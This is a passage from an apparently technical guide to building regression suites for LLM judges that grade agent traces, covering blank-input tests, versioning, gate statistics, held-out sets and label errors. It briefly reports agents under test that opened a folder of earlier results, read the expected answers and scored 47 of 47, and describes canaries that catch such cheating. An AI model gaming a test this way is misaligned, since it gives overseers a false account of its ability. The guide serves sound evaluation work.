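All four combinations passed the clone test perfectly, but Qwen2.5 with the strict instruction often failed to choose the better answer, mostly because it declared a tie. A judge that always declared a tie would also pass the clone test, so the suite also needs cases where one answer is better.

Errors on blank inputs should be counted separately. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but stated a preference on all 80 pairs of blank ones. A reader who saw only the combined error rate of 67% could conclude that the judge invents preferences most of the time, although it did so only on blank input.

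Most graders of agent work read one trace at a time, so for them the clone test means grading the same trace repeatedly. The blank test needs no changes. The team can test the grader with an empty file, a judge's answer that the parser can't read, and Ana's request with no steps or reply. None of these should produce a pass.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* shows what can happen without such a test. A program was rewriting a judge's prompt and keeping whichever version produced scores closest to human ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5. One version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from the original judge's 0.96 to 0.92, so the program chose the broken prompt.

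A regression suite should count unreadable answers separately, not as passes or middling scores. Usami and colleagues reject a whole test run if more than 1% of its answers are unreadable. One model failed this rule because 34% of its answers were wrapped in formatting marks that the parser didn't accept.

### What to version and when to run the suite

Usami and colleagues treat a judge as six parts: the model weights, the input template, the rubric, the generation settings, the parser and the serving software. A grader of agent traces also has a renderer, and often rules for combining several verdicts. The team maintaining the grader should record the version of every part with each result.

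| Part | What to record | When to run the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full identifier, date of access, settings | The version, provider or settings change |
| Prompt, rubric and output format | Exact text and its hash | Any word or field changes |
| Renderer | Code version and length limits | The code or a limit changes |
| Parser and scoring rules | Code version and treatment of unreadable answers | The code changes |
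| Serving software | Version, if known | An upgrade |
| Policies and other reference documents | Version and date | A document changes, after people have updated the expected verdicts |

Small changes to a judge's setup can change its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which compared a judge's scores with reference ratings on 54 codebases, asking the judge to write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%, with the rubric's wording unchanged. The serving-software upgrade that lowered the detection rates of Mohammadi's reply-only judge changed 111 of that judge's 400 verdicts and 8 of the step-checking judge's, and a team that tracked only the prompts would have missed the cause.

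Automation makes these rules easier to follow. Mohammadi's project stores a hash of every judge prompt, and an automatic test fails if a prompt changes unexpectedly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed suite automatically whenever the model, prompt templates or main documents change.

A team also needs scheduled runs to catch unannounced changes to the model. Sunkavalli checked for these by rescoring the same 12 essays at the start, at the change of day and at the end of data collection. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) publishes access dates with its results and presents its ranking of judges as a snapshot.

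A new agent requires new test cases rather than a rerun of the old ones, especially if it has new tools or writes longer traces. Luo and Gao likewise say that a grader's error rates need to be estimated again after changes to the product or its traffic.

### How many clean traces a gate needs

A gate is a rule that blocks a new grader unless its results meet set limits. Suppose the gate requires no false alarms on 100 clean traces, and the grader meets it. Its true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If that rate is a, the chance of no false alarms in n independent traces is (1 − a)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

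upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 100 traces, this is 3.6%. That sounds small, but it matters a lot when most of the agent's work is correct. If r is the share of traces that are faulty and d is the share of those that the grader flags, then

precision = rd ÷ [rd + a(1 − r)]

Mohammadi calculates this for the step-checking judge, which caught 85.7% of faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean traces. In a set of 1,000 traces with a 5% fault rate, it would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty ones. With no false alarms, its precision would be 1.00. With a false alarm rate of 3.6%, it would also flag 34 of the 950 clean traces, and its precision would fall to 0.55.

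| True false alarm rate | Precision if 5% of traces are faulty | Precision if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% | 46% |
| 3.6% | 55% | 19% |

The upper limit falls below 1% if the grader judges 368 clean traces with no false alarms, or 555 with one. Some studies use a one-sided limit, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and lowers the 368 to 299. Usami and colleagues do this, so they report an upper limit of 2.9% for no errors in 102 pairs, whereas the two-sided limit would be 3.6%.

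Reading 92 traces four times each doesn't give 368 independent results, and neither does running one script 368 times, since those runs show little about other correct work. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on the scripted clean traces, but in the later test it flagged 4 of the 47 real runs that had passed the rule checks. All four runs contained a repeated call, so some of the flags may have been justified, but the results on the scripted traces didn't predict any of them.

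Small groups of faulty traces leave just as much doubt. If a grader catches all 20 planted faults of one type, its true detection rate could still be as low as 83%. If it catches all 50 of 50, the lower limit is 93%.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When a team already has a working grader, it mainly needs to know whether the new version is worse. The team should run both versions on the same cases so that it can compare them case by case. The two versions will probably give the same verdict on most cases, so the comparison depends on the lost cases, which only the old version got right, and the gained cases, which only the new version got right.

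Suppose the new version loses 12 cases and gains 3. If the versions were equally good, each of these 15 changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] ÷ 2¹⁵

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.035

Here C(15,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 changes. A result this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 28, so the new version is probably worse on cases like these. The number of unchanged cases doesn't affect this probability.

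The test also needs at least six changes in the same direction to bring p below 0.05, so a group of five cases can never reach that threshold. In the RAND experiment, GPT-4o caught three more planted violations than Claude Opus 4.5. Even if GPT-4o caught every violation that Opus did, the split would be 3 to 0 and p would be 0.25. Putting the reasons before the score improved agreement on a net five codebases, for which p is 0.06 at best.

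### A separate limit for each kind of case

A judge's average score can improve even when the judge gets much worse at catching one kind of error. Suppose a new prompt helps a judge catch 12 more repeated lookups but makes it miss 10 invented promises that it used to catch. The judge catches two more errors overall, and McNemar's test on all the cases gives a p of 0.83. For the promises alone, all 10 changed verdicts are for the worse, and p is 0.002.

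Real results show the same problem. In the RAND experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both had 81% overall accuracy on agent transcripts, but Gemini rejected four repaired transcripts and Opus missed five violations. In a later test by Usami and colleagues, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict instruction chose the better answer in 80% of 970 comparisons, enough to pass their gate. On questions about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%).

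*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) avoids a single accuracy figure by reporting the share of correct work that passes and the share of flawed work that fails. A regression suite can go further and set a limit for each kind of case, such as these:

| Kind of case | Possible gate |
|---|---|
| Correct traces | No false alarms on 368 varied traces, or a looser limit the team can afford |
| Planted faults | For each type, no significant loss against the old version and no fall in Δ beyond a set margin |
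| Confident false successes | No significant loss, and a minimum detection rate |
| Honest failures, blank inputs and past mistakes | Every case right in at least two of three readings |
| Harmless edits | No more changed verdicts than on repeated identical inputs |
| Unreadable answers | At most 1% of all answers |

The minimum detection rate helps catch a slow decline that the team could miss by comparing each version only with the previous one. Five updates in a row could each miss two more false successes than the version before. No single loss would be significant, but the last version would miss ten more than the first. The team can also compare each new version with a fixed old one.

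Adding gates also raises the chance of blocking a good grader by accident. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, that chance can reach 30%. Dividing the threshold by seven gives about 0.007, which would still catch the loss of ten promises. If a test's p-value falls between 0.007 and 0.05, the team can run more cases of that kind before deciding.

### Random variation

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same program. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of AI agents to flaky tests, and a grader can also make a test flaky. Setting the grader's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely next word, but its answers can still vary with how the server groups requests (*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, 2026).

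A gate that requires a perfect score can block a grader that hasn't changed. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the grader gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the team runs the grader three times on each case and takes the majority verdict, the chance rises to 94%, provided that errors are independent across runs.

Comparing a new grader with stored verdicts can show a regression when nothing has changed. Suppose a team fills a suite with 200 cases that the old grader got right in a single run, and each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong in another run. If the team reruns the same grader, it will get about 10 cases wrong and correct none, because the stored verdicts contained no errors. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.002, even though the grader is the same.

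The team can fix this by running the old version again alongside the new one. Both will make about 10 random errors, so the losses and gains should roughly balance. If the old model is no longer available, the team will need several stored results for each case to estimate the noise.

McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't show how much another run would differ. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* notes this limit and repeats some of its main comparisons for that reason. *AgentAssay* (2026) also builds regression tests for agents around repeated trials. Running a grader three times on every case may be too expensive. The team can instead run both versions once on every case, then several more times on the cases where their verdicts differ. It should also rerun them on a random sample of the other cases, because two versions can agree by chance.

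A case whose verdict keeps changing needs human review. The trace may be ambiguous, in which case the rubric needs another rule, or the case may be hard and the grader gets it right about half the time. A hard case is worth keeping, but it should count towards a detection rate and not block a release by itself.

### Tuning the prompt to the suite

Developers who fix every failure in a suite will eventually overfit the prompt to those cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's prompt reached 80% exact agreement with human ratings on the 15 codebases used to tune it, but only 52% on the full set of 54. If the 54 included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Most of the other ratings came from a model calibrated on human scores, so differences in the labels may explain part of the drop.

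*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) gives a clearer example because both sets had human labels. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues tuned a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 short texts, then tested it on 108 others. Agreement with the human labels, measured with a version of κ that penalises larger disagreements more, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 stayed at 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so the second set wasn't simply harder. The prompt seems to have fitted DeepSeek's behaviour on the first set too closely.

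To detect this, a team can divide the suite into development cases, which anyone may read, and held-out cases, for which the developers see only the scores. A clean trace and all its faulty copies must go in the same group, or the developers will have seen most of each held-out trace. Once someone reads a held-out failure to fix the prompt, that case becomes a development case and the team needs a replacement.

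Small held-out sets reveal very little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* claims real improvement for only one of its suites, where the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to just two cases, so even this is weak evidence. The paper's other held-out sets had between four and eight cases.

Held-out cases also have to be inaccessible to any judge that can open files. In the same report, agents under test found a folder with earlier results, read the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. In a sealed environment, the same system scored 68%.

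One of the 47 cases exposed the cheating by accident. The expected answer listed an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract, so no honest analysis could have passed. The team now adds such cases, called canaries, on purpose. For a pass-or-fail grader, a canary could be a correct trace stored with the wrong expected verdict. The suite would need several canaries, kept out of the normal scores, because the grader might match one by mistake.

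### Wrong labels, easy cases and retirement

Expected verdicts can be wrong, and a grader tuned to match them will get worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes software that labeled contract clauses by searching reviewers' records for a certain phrase. If the phrase was missing, the software labeled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. When an agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the judge followed the incorrect label and marked the report as an error. The program used to improve the agent then deleted the agent's tax rules.

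When a grader fails a case, someone should read the trace before changing anything. Luo and Gao test new judges on a fixed set of expert-checked conversations, separate from the sets that Meta regularly renews from live traffic.

If people review a label only when the new grader disagrees with it, the results will be biased toward that grader, because every correction will raise its score and the wrong labels it matches will stay in the suite. The team should also review a random sample of the labels that the new grader agrees with. After any correction, the team should rescore the old and new graders against the same labels.

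Some cases become too easy to show any improvement. If several grader versions in a row catch every skipped eligibility check, the team can keep a few of those cases, run the rest less often, and use the freed capacity for harder ones. New false successes from current agents are a good source of harder cases because their wording and mistakes may differ from those in older traces.

A case should leave the suite when its expected verdict no longer applies, for example because the shop has dropped its restocking fee or replaced the refund tool, but not because the grader keeps getting it wrong. The team should record the date and reason for each removal, and compare grader versions only on cases that both have graded. Otherwise, removing ten hard cases would look like an improvement in the grader. Anthropic found that suites stay in good condition when a dedicated team maintains the shared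 software and the people who know the product write most of the cases.
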